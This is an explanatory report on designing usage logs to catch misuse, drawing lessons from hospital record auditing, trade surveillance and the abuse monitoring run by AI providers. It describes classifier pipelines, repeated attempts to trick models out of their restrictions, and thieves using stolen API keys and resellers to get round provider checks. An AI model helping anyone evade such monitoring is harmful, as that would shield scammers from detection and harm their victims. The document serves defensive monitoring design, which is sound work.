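# Designing usage logs to catch misuse of AI systems, with lessons from health records and trade surveillance

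## How hospitals, financial markets and AI companies use logs to find misuse

A usage log records, in time order, who used a computer system, when, and what they did. Hospitals, financial firms and the companies that run AI models all keep such logs and search them for misuse, such as a clerk reading a neighbour's medical file, a trader placing orders to mislead other traders, or a customer using an AI model to write scam messages. The offender normally has permission to use the system. The use is wrong because of its purpose or what the user knows, which a password check can't detect.

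### Why these systems check afterwards

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's medical history stored on a computer. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) explains why hospitals rarely manage to restrict each record to the staff who treat that patient. Residents and medical students may change departments as often as once a week, so detailed access rules are hard to write and harder to keep current. Rules that are too strict can also interfere with care. A doctor who cannot open an unconscious patient's record may miss an allergy, and the patient may die. Hospitals therefore let many more people open each record than have a reason to, and rely on the log to catch those who misuse that access.

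In financial markets, misuse is hard to recognize from an order alone because it depends on the trader's intent. An order to buy shares looks the same whether the buyer has studied the company's accounts or heard about a takeover before the public did. A trader can also place a large order to make demand look stronger, intending to cancel it moments later, but many honest traders cancel orders too. The evidence that distinguishes misuse from honest trading, such as a takeover announcement the next day or a habit of cancelling when it benefits the trader, appears after the order is placed.

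An AI provider, the company that runs an AI model and offers access to it, has more power to block misuse in advance. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also runs real-time safeguards that stop certain outputs. But the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets a customer look for weaknesses in a computer network only with the owner's authorisation, yet authorised and unauthorised requests can be worded identically. Timing is also a problem, because a message that seems harmless alone can look different beside the rest of a long conversation or the user's other conversations, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes.

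Checking logs afterwards doesn't stop the first offence. It works best against misuse that people repeat or that the fear of discovery deters. Detection may come too late for a single act with irreversible results, such as help with a biological weapon, which is a good reason to keep some blocks in place however good the log is.

### From event to action

Hospitals, financial markets and AI companies follow much the same steps to find misuse, starting with an event. An event is one entry in the log, such as a record opened, an order placed or a request sent to a model. Fabbri and LeFevre describe a log at the University of Michigan's hospitals in which each event had four main fields: the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports. The log gained more than 4 million entries in one week.

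No privacy office can read 4 million entries, so a rule or a model marks some events, or groups of events, for human review. Each marked event or group is called an alert. A reviewer gathers whatever context the log lacks and decides whether the use was legitimate. Depending on that decision, the organization may close the alert, dismiss an employee, shut an account, or write to a regulator or the police.

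In *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record*, UNC Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, describes how it checks employees' access to patient records. Its software combines the record system's activity reports with personnel data, so it can raise an alert when an employee opens the file of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or prominent person. The privacy office must follow up every alert, with help from supervisors where necessary. The matter ends there if the employee had a work-related purpose; otherwise, the sanctions policy applies.

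AI services follow the same steps, with more automation. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* covers the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. Classifiers, models trained to sort content into categories, check both the customer's requests and the model's answers for harmful material. A second stage scores patterns, taking into account how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the customer seems to intend it. Repeated attempts to trick the model out of its restrictions would suggest intent. By default, another AI model then reviews a sample of the flagged content, and Microsoft's employees may review cases when its confidence is too low. Microsoft emails the customer about confirmed abuse and, unless the case is severe or recurring, usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending access.

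### How to measure the monitoring

A false positive is an alert about use that turns out to be legitimate. People often confuse two measures of how well a monitoring system avoids false positives. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate events or accounts that the system flags. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be misuse.

Recall is the share of real misuse that produces an alert. Suppose a hospital's staff open 40 records improperly in a month, and the monitoring software raises 50 alerts, 10 of them for those improper openings. Precision is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. Recall is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. Reviewers can work out precision from their own case files, but recall is much harder to know because it requires counting the misuse that nobody caught.

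The base rate is the share of all events or accounts that involve misuse. When it is very low, even a small false positive rate can produce false alarms that far outnumber the real cases.

### Hospitals: the duty to log and the duty to look

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals and other healthcare organisations, along with the contractors who handle patient data for them. Its text, in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding patient data and, as a separate duty, procedures to review audit logs and access reports regularly. The rule also requires a unique identifier for every user, a procedure for reaching records in an emergency, and sanctions for staff who break the organisation's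 security policies.

The rule does not specify how often "regularly" is, or how much of the log a reviewer must cover. Each organisation can choose measures that are reasonable for its size, costs and risks. The US Department of Health and Human Services has been planning an overhaul, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) puts the projected date of the final rule at July 2027, moved back from May 2026. The existing duties therefore still apply, and regulators enforce them. The National Law Review reported that BayCare, a healthcare provider, agreed to pay $800,000 to settle allegations that included a failure to review system activity regularly.

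### A Florida hospital that logged and did not look

*Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a case study from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, describes how an employee misused patient records at a non-profit hospital business with 22 locations in Florida. The system logged his searches, but nobody was reviewing the log. He registered patients in an emergency room, a job that gave him access to records across central Florida. In 2009 a manager of two chiropractic clinics, who volunteered at the hospital, recruited him to find patients who had been in car accidents. The manager paid for their contact details, and callers then offered the patients chiropractic and legal services.

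In July 2011 the hospital fired him for a different offence, opening the record of a doctor who had been shot dead in a hospital parking garage. The hospital did not check what else he had opened. About a week later, the conspirators recruited his wife, who also worked there, to carry on, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Florida Hospital Employee Sentenced To Federal Prison For Data Theft* (2013).

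The hospital learned of the misuse through a complaint. In August 2011 one of its nurses reported a call about her daughter, who had come to the emergency room after a traffic accident. The caller knew the details of the accident and offered a lawyer. The hospital looked up the daughter in the log only after this complaint, and found that the wife and another employee had opened her record improperly. It fired both, examined the log more widely and took the case to law enforcement.

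When investigators searched the log, they found that someone using the first employee's password had viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients between late 2009 and July 2011. Other registration staff normally opened about 12,100 records over the same period. Many of the patients whose information was viewed had gone to emergency rooms where the employee did not work. The log also showed that he paged through screens listing ten patients each, spending less than a second on most of them. He stayed longer when a patient had been in a car accident or when he went on to open more of the record. The hospital identified more than 12,000 accident patients whose records he had improperly opened.

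Proving who had done it was harder because staff shared passwords and the system let one person log in at several computers at once. The hospital matched the log against payroll records and found that the improper access came from terminals the employee used, while he was clocked in. Bank and telephone records showed the payments and contacts between him and the clinic manager, which no access log could have shown. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 12 months and a day. The clinic manager received four years, and the wife received two years' probation.

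CMS says the scheme lasted three years. Its account starts in late 2009, but the U.S. Attorney's Office dates the start to January 2009, which fits that figure better. CMS chose this extreme case to illustrate what an audit log can do. A single look at a neighbour's file would be far harder to spot than a total sixty-three times the norm. Still, the lapse is striking because, with a total that large, periodically comparing each clerk's count with those of colleagues would very probably have exposed him.

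The hospital was not unusual in relying on complaints. CMS cites a 2013 Minnesota survey in which only about 34 per cent of hospitals and 57 per cent of clinics with EHR systems monitored and audited unauthorised access in response to the systems' alerts.

### Financial markets: firms that must report their own clients

Trade surveillance is the monitoring of orders and trades for market manipulation and insider dealing, which is trading on information the public does not have. In the UK, Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, *Prevention and detection of market abuse*, requires trading venues to have effective systems to prevent and detect abuse. Brokers and others who arrange or execute trades professionally must have systems to detect and report it. When such a firm reasonably suspects that an order or trade could be abusive, it must send a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR)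 without delay to the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The article comes from EU law, under which firms report to their national regulators.

The duty covers orders that never became trades, since traders can use them to manipulate a market. In the United States, regulators also have a shared log, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which links orders in shares and options across brokers and exchanges.

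Firms vary widely in how well they do this. The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022), which draws mainly on small and medium-sized firms, describes some comprehensive systems fitted closely to each firm's risks, and some firms with little or no monitoring. It also reports that some firms left surveillance entirely to the trading desk, where pay can depend on the clients whose orders look suspicious, and where staff who know what triggers an alert might tell clients.

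### AI providers: rules the companies write themselves

AI providers look for misuse mainly under their own usage policies. Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including developers and their users. Its Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or remove them. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff assess it in context. The company may ban the user, who can appeal. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. AI providers also face the commercial conflict that worries the FCA, because many of the accounts they police belong to paying customers.

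Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for breaching its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, so the total does not measure dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the serious cases that the company considers most notable. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. One group ran a network of fake dating apps to defraud users, and others built systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

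### Where the settings differ

| | Hospitals | Financial markets | AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders or outsiders | Mostly insiders: the hospital's own staff | Both: clients and the firm's own traders | Mostly outsiders: customers and their users |
| Identity | Known, unless staff share passwords | Usually known to the broker, less visible to other firms | Often only an account, and one person may hold several |
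| Legitimate reason | The job requires this patient's record | Trading that neither exploits inside information nor misleads others | Any purpose the provider's policy allows |
| Who suffers | The patient | Other investors | Often people with no account, such as the targets of a scam |

AI providers have the hardest task of the three because they know the least about who their users are and what legitimate reasons they might have. The Florida hospital could ask whether a registration clerk had any business with patients at another site, and could check the suspect's hours against the payroll. An AI provider has no payroll for its customers and often no record of why they made a request. When a developer builds a product on the model, the provider may see only the developer's account and not the person typing. For some sensitive work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, Anthropic runs verification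 programmes in which users apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic therefore knows a little more about who those users are and what their work involves, though still less than a hospital knows about its staff.

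## Deciding what each entry records and whom it identifies

Nobody can go back and record a fact that the log left out, so the choice of fields (the separate pieces of information in each entry) limits every later investigation. A good way to choose fields is to list the kinds of misuse that matter, write down what an investigator would ask about each, and pick the fields needed to answer those questions.

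| Misuse | What an investigator would ask | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reads a neighbour's medical file | Who opened it, what did they see, and did they have any part in this patient's care? | Employee, patient, time, part of the record |
| A trader places orders to mislead others | How soon did the trader cancel, and what did they trade in the meantime? | Trader, every change to each order, precise time |
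| A customer uses an AI model to write scam messages | What did they ask for, did the model help, and do they have other accounts? | Account, conversation, request, answer, connection and payment details |

Some of the answers come from outside the log. Appointment and staffing records show whether the clerk had any part in the patient's care, so the log needs to use the same employee and patient numbers as those systems.

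*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that write software. The log is meant to show an auditor which model and tools affected a code change, whether the agent followed company policy, and whether a person reviewed the work. But the format makes the names of the models and reviewers optional, so if the reviewer's name is blank, the auditor can't tell whether nobody reviewed the change or nobody recorded who did. Designers can catch this mistake by filling in only the required fields and trying to answer each of the auditor's questions from that entry.

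### Hospitals: who opened which part of the record

In the four-field hospital log Fabbri and LeFevre described, an entry might read "3 March 14:32, user 5127, patient 88204, viewed lab reports". An investigator can use such entries to list everyone who opened one patient's file, or every file one employee opened. To show who had used a shared password, the Florida hospital also had to know which terminal the access came from.

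The US government's certification rules for health record software require more than the four fields. *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information* requires the software to record when a user adds, changes, deletes, looks up, prints or copies health information, and when anyone changes a user's access rights. If someone alters a record, an investigator must be able to find out what it contained before. Logging must be on by default, and the software must let only a limited group of users turn it off.

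The official guidance also says that each entry must give the category of information the user saw, such as the medication list, but need not name the drugs. This seems a sensible compromise, because the category is enough to show that a clerk who needed an address also opened test results, and leaving out the details avoids creating a second copy of the medical record inside the log.

The rules for certified record software cover copying only when the user does it through that software, so if an employee selects text on the screen and copies it with Windows, the log may show only that they viewed the page. Since September 2017, a developer has also been able to pass this part of certification by declaring that its product complies. A hospital that buys certified software can check the logging itself by opening a test patient's file, printing a page, changing a value and reading the resulting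 log entries.

### A Finnish hospital that logged departments instead of people

*I v. Finland* (2008), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerns a nurse who worked in a public hospital's eye clinic and was treated for HIV at the same hospital's infectious diseases clinic. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. At the time, hospital staff had free access to the patient register, which included diagnoses. That summer the hospital allowed only the clinic treating her to see her record and registered her under a false name.

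In November 1996 a hospital patient asked the county authorities to find out who had opened her record. The head of the hospital's archives replied that nobody could tell. The system showed only the last five times a record had been opened, and it listed the department, not the person. It deleted even those entries once the file went back to the archives. The county authorities said that the hospital should log every access, so that an individual could be held responsible for a leak. The hospital changed its system to do this in March 1998.

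The change could not recover the missing evidence. When she sued, the Court of Appeal believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks but found no firm evidence that anyone had opened her record unlawfully. She lost, and the court ordered her to pay more than €5,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

The European court ruled unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. The Finnish courts had asked her to prove a leak, overlooking that the hospital's poor record-keeping had left her without the proof. The judges said she would have been in a better position if the hospital had either restricted her file to the staff treating her or logged everyone who opened it. They awarded her €8,000 for distress and about €25,800 for legal costs.

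The court decided the case because the hospital had broken a Finnish law requiring it to secure personal data against unlawful access, so the judgment does not create a general duty to keep access logs. The court also wanted protection that would prevent unauthorised access, so the judgment offers little support to an organisation that opens its records to everyone and relies on a log. The ruling does not directly bind private AI companies.

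Its reasoning about proof is still useful to a designer, because victims of AI misuse are in much the same position as the nurse. Someone who loses money to a scammer can't see the AI provider's log, and may not know that an AI model wrote the messages. If the log can't link the messages to an account, the victim has no other way to prove which account produced them.

### Markets: following one order through many firms

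The Finnish hospital could fix its log by itself because it ran the whole system. But in the United States, an order to buy shares may pass through several brokers and exchanges, each with its own records. Regulators used to piece these together from separate databases, including one for Nasdaq shares that dates from a 1996 settlement and one for options that dates from a 2000 settlement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this work as slow and prone to error. Investigators could link two sets of records only if both contained the same identifying fields in enough detail, and some did not.

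CAT, the shared log that the SEC ordered in 2012, solves this by having every firm report its part of an order's history. Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker reports that it received the order, with the time, the terms and a code for the customer. If the broker sends the order to an exchange, the broker reports sending it and the exchange reports receiving it. More reports follow if the customer changes the price, cancels the order or gets the shares. The identifiers in each report match those in the reports before and after it, so CAT can join the reports into one history.

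A regulator can then look for a trader who places a large buy order, sells at the higher price it produces, and immediately cancels the buy order. The regulator can see this pattern even if the two orders went through different brokers, neither of whom could see it alone.

Finding this sequence depends on accurate clocks. The sale might happen 20 milliseconds after ten o'clock on one exchange, and the trader might cancel the large order on another exchange at 50 milliseconds past. If the second exchange's clock runs 40 milliseconds slow, it records the cancellation at 10 milliseconds past, before the sale, and the suspicious sequence disappears from the records. CAT therefore requires firms to synchronise their clocks. The US certification rules for health record software require synchronised clocks too, since hospital investigators also match entries from different systems.

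Unlike an account number, CAT's customer code stays the same when a customer uses several brokers. The original plan also put names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers into the database, but the SEC has removed them after a long dispute over privacy. A regulator who needs a name now has to get it elsewhere, for example through an older system in which brokers answer requests for trading data. An AI provider could similarly put a stable code in the log and keep the customer's name in a separate database that fewer staff can open.

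#### What CAT costs and where it stands

CAT's designers planned for more than 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, and the actual volume has been significantly higher. The SEC estimated in 2016 that running the system would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was more than $248 million. Even at the planned volume, that is only about $17 per million records, so CAT is expensive mainly because it holds so many. An AI provider may log fewer events than CAT, but a single request and its answer can run to many pages of text.

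Cost-cutting has since brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Some of the savings come from changes the SEC approved in March 2026 that shorten retention, reduce processing, and remove functions that regulators rarely used (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). Before building a function, a designer can ask whether investigators will use it.

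CAT's legal position is unsettled. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in place. A year later a federal appeals court threw out the SEC order on how to fund it. In August 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, announced plans to change the funding and rescind the 2012 rule that created CAT (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The SEC would also consider whether it had the resources to oversee the system itself. These disputes are about who should pay for CAT, who should be in charge and how much personal data it needs, and they don't cast doubt on linking records through shared identifiers.

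### A sample entry for one request to an AI model

The entry below, with invented values, records a request to write messages to the target of a romance scam. The customer is a developer whose app uses the provider's model through an API, a channel for requests from other software. The app sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the developer's account.

| Field | Example | What an investigator loses without it |
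|---|---|---|
| Request number and time | 70418; 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | The order of events, and the means to match this entry to the developer's own log |
| Account | 3391 | The link to a customer and to the customer's other requests |
| API key | Key 2 of 5 (a label, never the key itself) | Which of the customer's programs sent the request, and which key to cancel after a theft |
| End user | A code that the developer assigns | The means to separate one scammer from the app's other users |
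| Session | 8c1 | The rest of the conversation |
| Connection | Network address, country, type of device | Signs that someone else has taken over the account |
| Model version | Requested: Model X. Used: Model X, 1 October release | Which model produced the answer |
| Input | Link to the stored request and attachments | What the user wanted |
| Output | Link to the stored answer | Whether the model helped or refused |
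| Safety-classifier scores | Fraud 0.91, cyberattack 0.03; classifier version 14 | Whether the classifier noticed the problem |
| Action taken | Answered; sent for human review | Whether the provider acted on the warning |

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes an automated check for compliance with the EU's AI law. The check looks for a similar but shorter list: an identifier for the AI system, a time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. It also reports a fault if an entry has lost its link to the input and output, or if the log doesn't identify the version of the system.

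Each entry should identify the model version, because a provider can change the model behind a name. Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that produced the answer, and in their example only the latter has a release date. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that investigators of a serious incident must be able to establish the system's state at the time, and that EU law points towards some way of attesting the model version but does not yet define one. The provider's instructions to the model and its safety settings can also change the answer, so the entry should identify those too.

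Storing the output is important because an investigator who has only the input can't tell whether the model refused a scammer's request or produced fifty finished messages. Sending the request again won't answer that question, since a model can respond differently the second time.

Each entry should record both the scores and the action taken, because together they help show why misuse was missed. If a missed fraud case scored 0.02, the provider needs a better classifier. If it scored 0.91 and nobody reviewed it, the provider needs more reviewers or a better way of ordering their work. Scores from different versions of a classifier may not be comparable, so the example includes the version number.

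A provider can keep the input and output in a separate store and put only a link in the log entry. It can then restrict who reads conversations and delete the text earlier than the rest of the entry. Recording only a sample of requests is a riskier way to save space. If a provider logs a random 1% of requests and a scammer makes ten, the chance of capturing any of them is less than one in ten. *ComplianceAtlas* treats sampling as a fault in the logging of high-risk systems.

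### What the business customer has to record

A company that gives its employees an AI model, or builds an app on one, needs its own log because it can record details the provider can't see, such as which employee or app user typed a request and what job they were doing.

Kainan and Hershman describe two ways to collect a usage log. The software that connects the model to its tools, which they call a harness, can report each prompt, tool call and reply as it happens. Alternatively, the company can send all its model traffic through a proxy, a program that passes messages between its staff and the provider and records them. The proxy works even with software that reports nothing, but it misses employees who bypass it with a personal account. They present this as a design and do not report results from using it.

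The company's log has the names and the provider's has the safety scores, so the two are far more useful together. Both should record the same request number so that investigators can match the entries, just as CAT's reports share identifiers so that regulators can link them.

### When the account and the person are different

An investigator who has every field in the sample entry may still blame the wrong person, because the account only shows whose credentials were used for the request, and someone else may have been using them.

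Sometimes customers make it hard to tell where a request came from. The Florida hospital's staff shared passwords, and developers can share API keys in the same way. If five programs use one key, the provider sees a single stream of requests and can't block a misbehaving program without blocking the other four. Using a separate key for each program or team takes little effort and mostly solves this.

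Theft is harder to deal with. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes research by Okta, which sells login security. Thieves use malware to copy API keys and session tokens, the small files that keep a person logged in, from victims' computers. A thief who reuses a token gets into the account without a password or the second check that many services require at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of still-working session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised, and one organisation's bill came to nearly $1 million.

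When someone uses a stolen account, the provider's log records their requests under the victim's account. A sudden change of country or device may reveal the theft, but Kirk reports that thieves use special browsers and networks of intermediary computers to evade such checks. A reviewer should therefore consider theft before suspending a long-standing customer for a sudden burst of misuse.

Resellers also make it harder to tell who sent a request. Kirk describes a service called Poison Claude that collected $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business and used them to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Their requests reached Anthropic through the reseller, so one account could contain requests from many strangers, and one person's requests could be scattered over several accounts. Counting suspicious requests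 by account can therefore overstate or understate what one person did. Closing an account may cut off customers who did nothing harmful while the offender continues through another.

Resellers need a steady supply of new accounts. At one AI video company that offered free trials, Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from 251 network addresses, an average of more than 400 each. A provider that records the address at sign-up can catch an operation that reuses addresses this heavily. Okta profits from concern about account fraud, and its figures come from one batch of stolen data and a few services. They are good evidence that criminals use these methods, but they don't show what share of AI accounts is stolen or fake.

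### What identity checks add

Each kind of check establishes something different about the user, and none of them shows who is typing a year later.

| Check | What it adds | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A way to contact the user | Almost nothing to fake in bulk |
| Phone number or payment card | A link between accounts that share it, and a small cost for each new account | Stolen cards and rented numbers pass; some honest users have neither |
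| Passkey, a login credential held on the user's device | Good evidence that the same device is logging in | Does not reveal the user's name, and does not stop the theft of a session that is already open |
| Identity document | A named person | Expense, delay, exclusion of people without documents, and a store of sensitive data to protect |
| Proof of employer and purpose | A legitimate reason to compare with later requests | Staff time to assess each application; hard for independent researchers to supply |

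Kirk recommends passkeys against fake sign-ups and says that Okta has not yet seen them used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That may be partly because many services still accept methods that are easier for fraudsters to use. For stolen API keys, Kirk suggests setting a spending limit and restricting the key to listed network addresses. Both measures are inexpensive, and neither requires identity documents.

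It makes more sense to ask for strong proof where a request could do serious harm than to demand documents from every user, which would burden many people to identify a few. Anthropic's verification programmes, for users who want adjusted safeguards, follow this approach. A provider that runs such a scheme should also record the user's verification status and the approved work in the log. If the provider approved a security firm to test its own clients' networks, a reviewer can ask why the firm's account is probing a hospital. These details are the closest equivalent to the job title that a hospital privacy office can look up.

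Verification also makes an account more attractive to steal, because the thief gets its looser safeguards. Verified accounts therefore need stronger protection than ordinary ones, such as limiting access to fixed network addresses and requiring a fresh login before the most sensitive work.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, education and migration control, and Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it to write a scam, so the requirement does not cover much of the misuse that AI providers look for.

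Three articles of the Act deal with logs. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts its name on it, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
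- Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers for the logs that they control. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires them to monitor the system and report serious incidents. For both providers and deployers, the minimum period for keeping logs is normally six months.

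The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three articles but left their wording alone.

| System | When Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date on |
| Systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design has not changed |

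Older copies of the Act still give 2 August 2026 as the date for the Annex III uses. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the delay has left a gap. People affected by certain decisions have had a right to an explanation since that date, but the duty to keep the logs that might support one starts sixteen months later.

Article 12 sets minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act states what the logs are for and lets the designer choose the fields. *ComplianceAtlas* calls its six fields mandatory, but that list is its own interpretation and does not appear in Article 12.

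*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a company could therefore comply with the wording and still have a log that doesn't help an investigator. For example, a recruiter might use a system to rank job applicants and accept every ranking without opening an application. A log of inputs, outputs and model versions would look normal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures arise from how people delegate to a system and supervise it. To detect this failure, the log would have to record which applications the recruiter opened, for how long, and whether they ever changed the ranking.

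Several companies may hold parts of that history. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines firms that build recruitment systems on another company's model. The firm is responsible for complying with the Act, but it depends on the model's supplier for much of the technical information. The supplier may know exactly which model version ran, the firm may know how its software turned the answer into a ranking, and the employer may know what the recruiter did next. The Act requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs. They can use that agreement to decide who records each field and which request number will appear in both logs.

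## Flagging single accesses that have no evident legitimate reason

Comparing totals could have exposed the Florida clerk, but not an employee who looks once at an ex-husband's file. To find that kind of misuse, a hospital has to judge each access separately, meaning each time someone opens a record. Hospitals began with fixed rules that describe suspicious situations. Researchers then tried searching the hospital's other records for a legitimate reason for the access and training models on cases that security staff had already judged.

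### Fixed rules

A fixed rule describes a situation in which staff are more likely to snoop, and the software raises an alert whenever an access fits it. UNC Health has such rules for co-workers, relatives, neighbours and prominent people. According to Imprivata (2015), a company that sells software for controlling access to records, these rules typically treat people in the same department as co-workers and people with the same surname as relatives. Fabbri and LeFevre cite the singer Britney Spears as a prominent patient whose record hospital employees opened improperly in 2008.

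These rules are easy to write and to explain to staff, but they are crude. A nurse called Smith sets off the family rule when she opens the file of any patient called Smith, but the rule misses her opening the file of a sister who has changed her surname. None of the four rules would have flagged the Florida clerk, because the accident victims were mostly strangers to him.

Hospitals widely adopted such rules before anyone had measured how well they worked, according to Hedda's master's thesis, *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*. A related study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018), tested the rules on 8 million accesses from one week in a large record system. The researchers found at least one of five simple clinical reasons for between 16% and 43% of the accesses that the rules flagged as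 high-risk.

If those accesses were legitimate, the precision of the rules was at most 57% to 84%. It was probably much lower, because five reasons can't cover all the work of a hospital, so an access that fits none of them may still be proper. The rules also flagged accesses more often than the researchers' theory predicted, possibly because staff and their families often go to the staff member's own hospital for treatment, and colleagues have to open their files.

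Imprivata also complains that most of the accesses reviewers check are appropriate, and that each one takes time to investigate by hand. It has a product to sell, but the study's findings are consistent with its claim. A hospital that already uses fixed rules can run the search for simple reasons before an alert reaches a reviewer. On the study's figures, that would remove about a sixth to two-fifths of the alerts.

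### Searching the hospital's records for a reason

Fabbri and LeFevre extended the search for reasons to every access, so that reviewers need to look only at accesses without one. They called this explanation-based auditing. Suppose the log shows that Dr Dave opened three patients' records. For each access, the software starts from the patient, follows links through the hospital's database, and checks whether they lead back to Dr Dave.

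| Access | Links from the patient | Reason found |
|---|---|---|
| Dave opened Alice's record | Alice → her appointment → Dave | Alice had an appointment with Dave |
| Dave opened Bob's record | Bob → his appointment → Dr Mike → paediatrics department → Dave | Bob had an appointment with Mike, who works in Dave's department |
| Dave opened Carol's record | Carol → her appointment → Dr Ruth → surgery department | None, because nothing links Ruth or her department to Dave |

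Carol's appointment explains why someone at the hospital opened her record, but not why Dave did. The links have to form a complete path from the patient to the employee.

Each pattern of links is a template that can explain many accesses by different people. An administrator could write the templates by hand but may not know every reason that staff open records, so Fabbri and LeFevre wrote software to suggest templates. It builds paths one link at a time and counts how many accesses each path could explain. In their test, it dropped any path that could explain less than 1% of accesses. Adding a link never increases that share, so the software can also skip every longer path that starts with a dropped one. Six days of data produced 277 templates, few enough for an administrator to read and approve.

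The software can turn each result into a sentence such as "Alice had an appointment with Dave on 1 January". Fabbri and LeFevre wanted patients to see these sentences beside a list of everyone who had opened their record, so they could report any access that looked wrong. A reviewer can also check such a sentence against the appointment book, which is harder to do with a suspicion score alone.

### What the method explained at Michigan

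Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on one week of the Michigan hospitals' log, in which 12,000 users opened the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. Simple templates explained 90% of these accesses. An access counted as explained if an appointment, a visit or a document, such as a doctor's note, linked the patient to the user, or if the same user had opened the record before.

Most of the 90% came from repeat accesses. The templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses, in which a user opened a patient's record for the first time in the log. The log covered one week, so some of these "first" accesses were repeats of earlier ones. But the main difficulty was that an appointment usually names only the doctor. A nurse who prepares the patient has a good reason to open the record, but the database doesn't record it. About 75% of first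 accesses were to records of patients who had an appointment, visit or document, but it usually named a different member of staff.

To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the log to infer who worked together. Two people who open the same patients' records are probably colleagues, especially if few others open those records. For each patient whose record two users both opened, their formula adds 1/n² to the strength of the users' connection, where n is the total number of users who opened that record. A record that only those two opened adds 1/4, while one that 20 people opened adds 1/400. Software then grouped users who had strong connections to one another.

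One group clearly came from the cancer centre. Another came from psychiatric care and included medical students who were working there that week. The hospital's department codes put medical students in their own category and gave doctors and nurses on the same team different codes, so the inferred groups explained more accesses than the codes did. A hospital has to recalculate the groups regularly as students move on.

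With the groups added, the method explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day, which Fabbri and LeFevre had set aside for testing. If the same share held all week, about 270,000 accesses would remain unexplained. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 22,500 hours, or a week's work for more than 560 people.

Most of those accesses are probably innocent. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous drips throughout the hospital. The data did not record which patients those nurses helped. Connecting more of the hospital's records can reduce the number of unexplained accesses. When Fabbri and LeFevre added laboratory, medication and radiology orders, the share of first accesses that the shortest templates could explain rose from 13% to 34%.

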